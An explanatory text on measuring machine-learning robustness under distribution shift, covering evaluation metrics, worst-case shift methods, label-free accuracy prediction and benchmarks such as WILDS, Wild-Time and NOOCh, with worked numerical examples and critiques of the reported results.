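When each user is a domain and there are thousands of them, the worst domain may be a single unusual user. For a dataset of product reviews by 2,586 users, Koh and colleagues instead report accuracy at the 10th percentile, the level that 90% of users reach or exceed. Accuracy was 53.8% at the 10th percentile and 71.9% on average. This metric does not show how low accuracy falls for the remaining 10% of users.

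Part of such a gap can also come from chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% for every user and each user has 75 reviews in the test set. The measured accuracies will then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/75}$, or 5.3 points, so the 10th percentile will be about 63% and the worst of 100 users will typically score about 57%.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on a threshold such as calling an image "cow" when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators can compute it on only hard positives (cows away from grass) and hard negatives (grass without cows). Suppose 90% of images with cows and 10% of images without cows show grass. A model that detects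 only grass has an AUC of 0.90 on all images but 0 on the hard ones, because it scores every hard negative above every hard positive.

A good AUC does not guarantee good decisions. If a model assigns probabilities between 0.3 and 0.4 to all hard positives and between 0.1 and 0.2 to all hard negatives, its AUC on hard examples is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it classifies every hard positive as negative.

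Log-likelihood, the usual training loss with its sign reversed, depends on these probabilities. For example, two models might both be right on 90% of examples. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, for an average log-likelihood of −0.19. The second gives it 0.99 and 0.001, for an average of −0.70. The two have the same accuracy, but the second is far more dangerous to rely on. The drawback is that a few confident errors can dominate the average, so a model can have higher accuracy than another but lower log-likelihood.

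Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches accuracy. The evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still predict poorly. A model that always predicts the more common of two labels, with a confidence equal to that label's frequency in the test set, has an ECE of 0. Errors in different groups can also cancel. Suppose four fifths of the test images have a usual background, and a model is 80% confident about every image but is right on 95% of the usual images and 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence on the unusual images is 60 percentage points too high. Calibration under shift therefore needs to be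 measured separately on the shifted examples.

### A small drop can mean a weak model

Whatever the metric, the ID–OOD gap is a poor measure of a model's quality, because a model that performs poorly in distribution has little performance to lose under shift. Navarro and colleagues' tests of trajectory predictors show this clearly. Their naive model receives only the vehicle's own past movement, while Wayformer, a transformer, also receives the map and the other road users. Each model makes six predictions per scenario. The main error measure is the distance in metres between the actual end point and the nearest predicted one, plus a small penalty if the model gave that prediction a low probability.

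| BackgroundAgents split | Error on seen scenarios | Error on unseen scenarios | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 12.02 | 13.40 | 11% |
| Wayformer | 2.90 | 3.49 | 20% |

The naive model is more robust than Wayformer by relative degradation, because its error grew by a smaller percentage under shift. But its error grew more in absolute terms, by 1.38 compared with 0.59 for Wayformer, and its error under shift is almost four times as large.

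Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. For an error metric $m$, they divide the error of a reference model $r$ by that of the predictor $p$, so that a ratio above 1 means the predictor did better. They do this on seen and unseen scenarios, take the geometric mean of the two ratios, and average over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of five metrics:

$$\text{score}(p, r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{seen}}(r)}{m_{\text{seen}}(p)} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{unseen}}(r)}{m_{\text{unseen}}(p)}}$$

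For the quality score, the reference is the naive model. For the stability score, it is the same predictor trained and tested on a random split of the data. On BackgroundAgents, Wayformer has a quality of 3.10 and a stability of 0.92, and the naive model has 1.00 and 0.95. Averaging over all three shifted splits gives:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
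| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues note that the two rankings are close to inverses of each other, and take this as a sign that the scores capture complementary aspects of robustness. The quality score works as it should, but the stability score repeats the problem of the wheat fields, because it compares errors on different scenarios. The naive model's stability is 1.19 on the Environments split, though the shift can hardly have improved the model. The scenarios were probably easier for it, since its error was 8.4 on the seen scenarios of that split and 11.2 on those of the random split. Without Environments, its average stability is 0.95 and it falls from first place to fourth, which removes most of the inversion. Testing the randomly trained model on the same unseen scenarios, after removing them from its training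 data, would give a fairer reference.

Averaging over metrics can also inflate a model's stability score. On BackgroundAgents, Wayformer's collision rate fell by 37% under shift while its four other errors rose by 20% to 29%. The test scenarios leave out some of the road users, so there were probably fewer to hit. Excluding the collision rate lowers Wayformer's stability from 0.92 to about 0.86. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

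Choosing a reference model for the quality score is difficult. A model that assumes constant velocity would be easier to interpret, but so weak that every serious predictor would look good by comparison. Effective robustness instead compares a model's OOD accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy.

### The worst case over chosen variables

All these scores need labelled data from a particular shifted distribution. Yu and colleagues distinguish this case from those where evaluators have only unlabelled test data or no test data. Without test data, an evaluator can still ask how badly a model would do if the available data were distributed differently. Worst-group accuracy is one answer, but it allows for a population made up entirely of one group, which may be unrealistic.

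Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator choose which variables may change. Their example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, partly from laboratory tests. Hospitals differ in how readily they order tests. The evaluator declares the test order $W$ mutable and the patients' demographics and disease status $Z$ immutable, and sets a proportion $1-\alpha$. The method then finds the share $1-\alpha$ of patients with the highest expected loss, on the condition that $Z$ is distributed among them as in the full data:

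$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z) \mid Z\big] = 1-\alpha$$

Here $\mu(W,Z)$ is the expected loss for patients with those values of $W$ and $Z$, and $h$, between 0 and 1, selects which patients are included. Without the condition, the method could simply pick the oldest patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let the patient population vary as well, the age distribution of the worst subsample changed substantially.

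They trained the model on data from an emergency department, estimated its worst-case accuracy on 10,000 held-out patients, and checked the estimate at a second hospital with similar patients. The first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients and the second for 23%. A worst-case subsample of 39% of the held-out patients also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched the estimate for that subsample. This is encouraging, but only one comparison within one hospital network. The estimate is meant as a lower bound, so accuracy at a real hospital could be well above it.

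Accuracy is also a weak metric here. In the dataset, 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnoses sepsis would be about 98% accurate. Its accuracy would also appear stable under shift, because the method holds disease status fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues partly address this by comparing the model with qSOFA, an established warning score. On the same subsamples, qSOFA did worse at every proportion. Their analysis also found that the model is riskier to use in a hospital that tests patients widely rather than selectively.

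*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) objects that it is hard to choose a plausible proportion of the data for the worst-case subsample. In its simulated example, doctors order a test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any proportion below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, a policy no real hospital would have. Healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not make up 27% of the data, so they can fill the whole subsample.

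Thams and colleagues limit the size of the change instead. They write the probability of a test order ($O=1$) given disease status $Y$ as a logistic function $\sigma$ and add a shift $\delta$ to the log-odds:

$$P_\delta(O = 1 \mid Y) = \sigma(-1 + 2Y + \delta_0 + \delta_1 Y)$$

For example, setting $\delta_0 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = 0$ raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The evaluator then looks for the $\delta$ within a chosen distance $\lambda$ of zero that gives the highest loss. Reweighting the existing examples can estimate the loss at a given $\delta$, but the estimate becomes very noisy when a few examples receive large weights. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic function of $\delta$. For a uniform change in testing, the slope of this function at zero is the average covariance between the loss and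 the test order among patients with the same disease status. More testing therefore raises the loss if the model does worse on tested patients than on untested ones with the same status.

They tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. With $\lambda = 2$, the worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with reweighted estimates took about 200 times as long and found a milder shift, which lowered accuracy to 88.9%. In one typical worst case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9% and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%, so the classifier probably relies on both cues.

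With $\lambda = 8$ the average drop was 23%, so the conclusion still depends on a number the evaluator picks. But unlike a proportion, $\lambda$ can be translated into testing rates or shares of bald women, and a doctor or other expert can judge whether these are realistic. Neither method can go beyond the available data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that evaluators cannot use emergency-department records to learn how a model would do in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in the emergency department. Thams and colleagues change how often attributes occur together, but not what a face with given attributes looks like.

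### Splitting a drop by cause

With labelled data from the shifted distribution, an evaluator can also examine why performance fell. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes the change in loss to three causes: more examples of kinds that were hard but common in training, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The first and third arise from changes in the inputs, and the second is concept shift.

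To make the split precise, let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the shifted one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$ under each one's relation of label to input. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

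Consider a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital with older patients:

| Patients | Share in training | Share at new hospital | Error in training | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle-aged | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Old | 0% | 40% | – | 40% |

The overall error rises from 7% to 25%. If $S$ is half young and half middle-aged, the three parts of this increase are 3, 2.5 and 12.5 points. Most of the increase then comes from old patients, whom the training data lacked, so collecting data on them would help more than revising the existing labels. But the split depends on $S$. If $S$ is one fifth young and four fifths middle-aged, the parts are 6, 4 and 8 points.

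### Predicting accuracy without test labels

Developers often have many inputs from the new setting but no labels for them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), a simple way to estimate a classifier's error rate in this case. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled validation images wrong. ATC finds the confidence level, say 0.7, below which exactly 100 of the 1,000 images fall. If 250 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.7, ATC predicts an error rate of 25%. In the paper's experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

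Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every shift. Unlabelled data reveal the new $P(X)$, but accuracy also depends on $P(Y|X)$. Suppose half the patients in the training data are sick, and a certain finding appears in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that diagnoses the disease whenever the finding is present is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, the finding appears in 78% of patients instead of 60%. Under label shift, the finding is still present in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so 80% of the new patients must be sick, and accuracy rises to 86%. Under covariate shift, patients with the finding are as likely to be sick as before, as are patients without it, and accuracy falls to 78%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so every method relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state it.

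Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested how well such assumptions hold. They applied ten prediction methods to 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. Since few of the methods estimate accuracy directly, they measured whether each one ranks the models correctly. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank among $n$ models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

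which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. They call a method effective on a dataset if $\rho$ exceeds 0.7. The table shows some of their results, including those for ATC and for Agreement, a method based on how often models agree with one another.

| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 9 |
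| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on artificial corruptions, such as added noise, but not on many natural shifts. The results only partly fit this conclusion, since nine methods were effective on the natural photographs in NICO++ and only four on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C, although the benchmark used only the most severe of those corruptions.

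The methods fail more clearly on spurious correlations. On the three datasets of this kind (the two in the table and CelebA, the celebrity photographs), no more than one method was effective. The likely reason is overconfidence. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies a blond man as not blond, so ATC counts the error as a correct prediction. When Yu and colleagues tried five of the methods on single categories of another dataset, without a strong spurious correlation, four ranked the models fairly well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.92, while the fifth method's correlation never exceeded 0.51. Noise may add to the problem on CelebA, whose test group has only 180 images. At 50% accuracy the standard error is 3.7 points, enough to change the order of similar models. But on Waterbirds one method ranked the models almost exactly backwards, with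 a correlation of −0.96, which noise cannot explain.

A high rank correlation is enough for choosing between models but not for deciding whether to use one, because a method can rank every model correctly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy directly for models that weren't used to develop the estimator. A small network, trained on many reference models, predicts accuracy from measures of how far a model's outputs on new data differ from its outputs on its training data. For a new model, only a short vector describing that model is adjusted. The average error was 3.8 points for image classifiers, compared with 17.5 for ATC. It was 4.7 points for five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, accessed only through their text outputs.

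The method needs no labels for the new data, but it needs the new model's results on other, labelled datasets to adjust the vector. It also compares outputs on new data with outputs on training data, and companies seldom release the training data for their language models. Most of the method's training examples are synthetic, and its image benchmarks, such as MNIST and ImageNet, were not built around a spurious correlation. A test on groups like the water birds on land would show whether it avoids the overconfidence that makes the older methods fail.

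## How are benchmarks built from records of where, when and by whom data were collected?

Many datasets come with records of their origin, such as the camera that took a photograph, the hospital that prepared a tissue slide, or the user who wrote a review. Designers can use these records as auxiliary variables without extra annotation, and the resulting tests resemble real use because deployed models often receive data from a new camera, hospital or year. However, a record of origin seldom isolates one cause. Two hospitals may differ in their stains, scanners and patients, whereas Waterbirds changes only the background.

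WILDS is the main benchmark of this kind. Koh and colleagues assembled it with specialists from the fields concerned and admitted a dataset only if it met three criteria:

1. Performance drop: standard models do much worse out of distribution than in distribution.
2. Real-world relevance: the split and the metric reflect a situation in which people would use the model.
3. Potential leverage: the training data come from several domains, and each example has a recorded domain, so a training method can learn what stays the same from one domain to the next.

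The table shows five of the ten datasets, with results from ERM training when the benchmark came out. The training used models that were standard at the time, such as ResNet-50 for the camera-trap photographs and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text.

| Dataset | Prediction | Domain | Metric | ID | OOD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Train-to-train |
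| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | Train-to-train |
| FMoW | Land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | Mixed-to-test |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Identities mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | Average |
| Amazon | Star rating | User | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9% | 53.8% | Average |

In the last two rows, the ID figure is average accuracy. The domains in the other five datasets are laboratory batches, families of molecules, wheat-imaging sessions, countries and code repositories.

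### New cameras

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps. The label is one of 182 classes, and one of these, "empty", accounts for about a third of the images. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, with 243 for training (Madras and Zemel count 245), 32 for validation and 48 for testing. They also held out photographs that the training cameras took on other days, which serve as the ID test set. A camera trap fires in short bursts, so they kept each burst within one split. Otherwise a model could meet near-copies of its training images in the test.

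The F1 score for a species is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct) and recall (the share of that species' photographs that the model identifies correctly). Macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with thousands. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare species are often the most important to monitor.

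The size of the gap depends heavily on this choice. Macro F1 fell by 16 points at new cameras, but accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Even that 4-point drop is weak evidence of harm, because accuracy differed by more between two held-out sets from the training cameras (82.5% and 75.7%). Part of the drop in macro F1 may come from which species each test set includes, because macro F1 averages over the species present and these differ between the splits. Koh and colleagues expect the gap to survive a comparison that controls for difficulty, but they did not run one.

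### New hospitals

Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so accuracy there is not an estimate of accuracy at a typical new hospital. Accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Part of this difference arises because they used data from the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training.

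The ID accuracy of 93.2% is probably too high to be a fair reference. The held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so some held-out patches probably share pixels with training images. Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison, moving one of the ten test slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a gap of 12 points instead of 23. They regard this gap as an underestimate because a single slide provides little training data. The shift therefore probably lowers accuracy by more than 12 points, but not necessarily by 23.

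Test accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report ten runs on this dataset, compared with three on most others.

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, comes closer to isolating the collection process. A laboratory ran the same experiment in 51 batches, each time applying the same 1,100 or more genetic treatments to human cells and photographing the result. The model has to identify the treatment from the photograph. It is trained on 33 batches and tested on 14 others. Accuracy on the test batches was 29.9%, compared with 39.8% for a model trained on some images from those batches. Every batch contains nearly the same treatments in the same numbers, so a change in label frequencies cannot explain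 the gap.

### Regions, identities and users

FMoW combines a shift over time with a shift across regions. The model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. The score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions. In one set of results, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which has far fewer images. Koh and colleagues found that this gap did not appear on held-out images from the training years.

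The size of the gap depends on the comparison here too. Worst-region accuracy was 57.4% on held-out images from the training years, which would make the gap about 25 points. The reported gap is 16 points because it is measured against a reference model that was trained on some of the later images and tested on others. Even this model reached only 48.6%, so the later images are apparently harder, at least in the worst region.

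Unlike the other datasets, CivilComments has an auxiliary variable that describes the content of a comment, not its origin. Eight yes/no values record whether the comment mentions men, women, LGBTQ people, Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people or White people. The comments that mention each identity are split into a toxic group and a non-toxic group, which gives 16 groups in total. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The score is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups.

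The resulting gap of 36.2 points is the largest in WILDS, but it combines bias about identities with a general tendency to miss toxic comments. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and a classifier misses 40% of toxic comments whatever they mention and makes no other errors. Its average accuracy is 96% and its accuracy on every toxic group is 60%, so it has a gap of 36 points without treating any identity differently. A comparison with toxic comments that mention no identity would separate the two effects.

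The Amazon dataset contains product reviews, and the users in the test set do not occur in training. (Koh and colleagues' overview lists 2,586 users in total, but their description puts 5,008 in the training set alone, so at least one of these figures is wrong.) They report that performance varies between users by a similar amount whether or not the users occurred in training. The gap of 18.1 points therefore mostly reflects differences between users and chance variation from having few reviews for each, rather than the users being new.

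### What later models have reached

*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on two of these datasets. Its method, FINO, reached a macro F1 of 52.9 at iWildCam's unseen cameras and a worst-region accuracy of 53.3% on FMoW. The earlier published systems it uses as references reached 52.0 and 51.8%. All four scores are above the ID scores that Koh and colleagues reported for ERM.

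The shifts may still reduce performance, because these are OOD scores and the newer models presumably do better in distribution as well. The newer models are also very different from the earlier ones. Gardès and colleagues started from DINOv3, a vision transformer that had learned general visual features without labels, and adapted it using metadata. On iWildCam, most of the improvement seems to come from those general features. With the DINOv3 network left unchanged and only a small classifier trained on top, macro F1 was already 51.4. Training the whole network on the labelled photographs lowered it to 43.4. On FMoW, the unchanged network reached 45.0%, so adaptation contributed more there.

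### Shifts that caused no appreciable drop

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they examined and left out. One records pedestrian stops by the New York police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy. The task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any automated version of it, and used the data only as a realistic example. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, which could be mistaken for the effect of a harmful subpopulation shift. However, models trained specifically on the groups and locations with the worst results did no better on them. The groups with the worst results were also not rare, as Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.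 Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were five times less likely to have one than White people stopped on the same suspicion.

Koh and colleagues used BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, to test how well a model identifies the kinds of object in an image. They tried splitting the data by user, weather, time and location, and generally found no substantial drop in performance. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset under the same types of shift, but for harder tasks, such as locating or outlining each object. Whether a shift hurts performance therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the auxiliary variable.

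For product reviews, the drop in performance also depends on which variable is used to divide the data. Koh and colleagues also divided the Amazon reviews by product category and by time, and Yelp reviews by user and by time. Many of these splits produced only modest drops. WILDS therefore includes the Amazon reviews divided by user, but not by category or time.

A dataset on how proteins bind to DNA in different cell types was unsuitable as a benchmark for other reasons. It did show a performance gap, but no model that Koh and colleagues trained could fit all the cell types at once, even with training data from each. The cell types also differed in difficulty, which made it hard to measure how much the shift reduced performance.

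Requiring a performance drop makes sense for a benchmark meant to improve training methods, because developers need datasets with room for improvement. But all ten datasets would show a drop whether the designers had examined 15 candidates or 150, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a new camera, hospital or year lowers performance. Counting the rejected datasets would not help, because Koh and colleagues present them only as examples and looked for candidates in fields where specialists were already struggling with distribution shift.

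The selection also affects conclusions about training methods. A method that gains 5 points under harmful shifts but loses 5 under harmless ones would look like a clear improvement on a benchmark that contains only harmful shifts. Developers who don't know which kind of shift they face would need results on both.

### Time as the auxiliary variable

Dates are among the most widely available records. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six tasks in which models train on earlier data and predict the labels of later data. Like Koh and colleagues, Yao, Choi and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance on the later data. They also required the shift to be gradual, because a method has a better chance of extrapolating a trend than of anticipating a sudden break.

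In the main evaluation, Eval-Fix, a single date separates the training data from the test data. The table shows ERM's results as percentages, using AUC for predicting death in hospital and accuracy for every other task. The OOD average weights each test period equally. A period is one year, or three years for the hospital records, which give admission dates only in three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy.

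| Task | Training years | Test years | ID | OOD average | Worst test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
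| News category from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Research field from a preprint's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

(For the satellite images, the main text of *Wild-Time* gives 2016 and 2017 as the test years, but its image counts match 2013 to 2017.)

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the figures in the table give an average drop of 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the ID score. For each dataset, they tried a range of split dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and kept the one with the largest gap. Even these lower figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a developer should expect from an arbitrary date.

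The satellite images come from the same source as FMoW in WILDS, and both benchmarks use the same type of network, yet the gap is 4 points in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 16 in WILDS. This is probably mainly because Yao and colleagues average over all regions, while Koh and colleagues score only the worst one. The WILDS test images are also limited to the latest years.

To check whether the later examples are simply harder, Yao and colleagues trained models on data from all periods and tested them on the later ones. The AUC for deaths in hospital rose from 72.9 to 91.0, and accuracy on headlines from 70.4% to 78.1%. They conclude that difficulty does not explain the drops on any of the tasks. But accuracy on readmissions fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, so the check provides no evidence that the passage of time caused the drop on that task. The scores of the models trained on all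 periods may also be inflated. The OOD test set contains every example from the later years, and the training data for a year normally consist of 80% or 90% of its examples. If Yao and colleagues used these sets unchanged, these models had been trained on most of the test examples. Holding the test examples out of the training data would remove this problem.

More elapsed time does not always mean a larger shift. On the satellite images and the hospital records, performance declined as the test data moved further from the training period. On the yearbook portraits, accuracy was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986, probably because hairstyles and clothes moved away from those of the training years and then partly back. A designer who measured the severity of the shift by the number of years would rank these two periods in the wrong order.

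A single split date also fits poorly with the way companies use models, since many retrain them regularly. The second evaluation, Eval-Stream, imitates this. At each time step $t$, the evaluator updates the model with the data from that step and tests it on the next $K$ steps. Let $r_t(k)$ be the performance, $k$ steps later, of the model updated at step $t$. Each update then has a mean result $a_t$ and a lowest result $w_t$:

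$$a_t = \frac{r_t(1) + \dots + r_t(K)}{K}, \qquad w_t = \min\{r_t(1), \dots, r_t(K)\}$$

The average score is the mean of $a_t$ over all updates, and the worst-case score is the mean of $w_t$.

For example, suppose $K = 2$. A model updated in 2010 scores 80% and 70% in the next two years, and after an update in 2011 it scores 78% and 74%. The average score is 75.5%. The worst-case score is 72%, the mean of the lowest scores after each update (70% and 74%). This is milder than the name "worst-case" suggests, because it averages one very bad year with the lowest scores from the other updates.

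Yao and colleagues set $K$ to 10 years for the portraits, 6 for the satellite images and preprints, and 3 for the headlines. This choice matters as much as the split date does in Eval-Fix. A company that retrains its model every year needs the result for $K = 1$, and a ten-year average would make the model look worse than it is in use.

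## How can annotations of a scene mark out objects in unusual contexts?

Some datasets include annotations of what each image shows. If annotators have outlined the cows and the grass, a designer can search directly for images of cows without grass instead of hoping that a new location contains some. Madras and Zemel applied their three-step recipe to annotations of this kind to build NOOCh (Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets).

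NOOCh starts from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. COCO's annotators outlined every object of certain kinds, such as cars, cows and bowls, and wrote five captions for each image. COCO-Stuff, an extension, adds outlines of things without a definite shape, such as grass, sky and road, which often make up an object's context. Together the two sets of outlines cover 171 categories, and each category becomes a yes/no task, such as whether an image contains a cow. COCO's test labels are not public, so Madras and Zemel pooled the labelled images and re-split them into 86,302 for training, 12,328 for validation and 24,657 for testing.

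The misleading examples in such a task are hard positives, where the object appears in an unusual context, and hard negatives, where the object is missing from a usual context. (POPE and ORIC, two later tests of vision-language models, use similar examples.) Both definitions depend on what "context" means, and Madras and Zemel define it in two ways.

### Context as a large object nearby

Their first definition, the co-occurrence criterion, assumes that a misleading cue has two properties. It often appears together with the target object, and it is easier to detect. If grass were harder to detect than cows, a model would gain nothing by looking for grass. Madras and Zemel use size as a proxy for ease of detection. Let $\text{Area}(C)$ be the total area that category $C$ covers in an image, or 0 if it is absent. The score of $C$ as a cue for the target $Y$ is

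$$A(C, Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y = 1]$$

This is the average difference in area over the training images that contain the target. $C$ counts as a context cue for $Y$ if the score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, which Madras and Zemel set to 0.05. The resulting pairs are plausible. Road is a cue for cars, dining tables for bowls, and both sea and sky for surfboards.

A second threshold, $\beta$, applies to the area of the cues in a single image:

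- An image is a hard positive if it contains the target, the target has at least one context cue, and every cue covers less than $\beta$.
- An image is a hard negative if it does not contain the target and at least one cue covers more than $\beta$.

The paper gives $\beta$ as 1 in the main text but as 0.1 in the appendix and the caption of the example images. The benchmark almost certainly uses 0.1. The areas must be shares of the image, because raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05 reduces the number of tasks with three cues from about 50 to about 15, and a change of 0.05 pixels could not have that effect. Grass cannot cover more than the whole image, so $\beta = 1$ would leave no hard negatives for cows, but NOOCh has 2,360 of them.

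A small example shows how the two thresholds work together. Suppose that four training images contain cows:

| Image | Grass | Cow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cow in a field | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two cows in a field | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cow beside a barn | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Cow in a stable | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The differences average 0.10, which is above 0.05, so grass is a cue for cows. If it is the only cue, a test image of a cow on a road is a hard positive, even if a strip of grass covers 4% of the picture. An image of a cow with grass covering half the picture is an easy positive. A meadow without cows is a hard negative, and an office without cows is an easy one. A close-up of a cow's head would also be a hard positive if it left little room for grass, even though the cow might be standing in a pasture and would be easy to recognize.

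The number of hard examples varies greatly between tasks. The table gives the counts for five of the twelve tasks that Madras and Zemel selected.

| Target | Test images with the target | Hard positives | Share of positives that are hard | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,585 | 1,539 | 60% | 949 |
| Bowl | 1,463 | 944 | 65% | 1,084 |
| Cow | 445 | 194 | 44% | 2,360 |
| Tie | 778 | 136 | 17% | 6,347 |
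| Kite | 451 | 55 | 12% | 6,725 |

Many of these examples are not unusual. In five of the twelve tasks, more than half of the positives are hard. Cars appear in the test set more often with little or no road in view than with a lot of it. Road is a cue for cars only because it covers a large area in some of the images. The hard negatives for kites make up 27% of the test set, and most of them are presumably ordinary photographs with plenty of sky and no kite. This is hard to reconcile with Madras and Zemel's description of out-of-context examples as uncommon in the training data.

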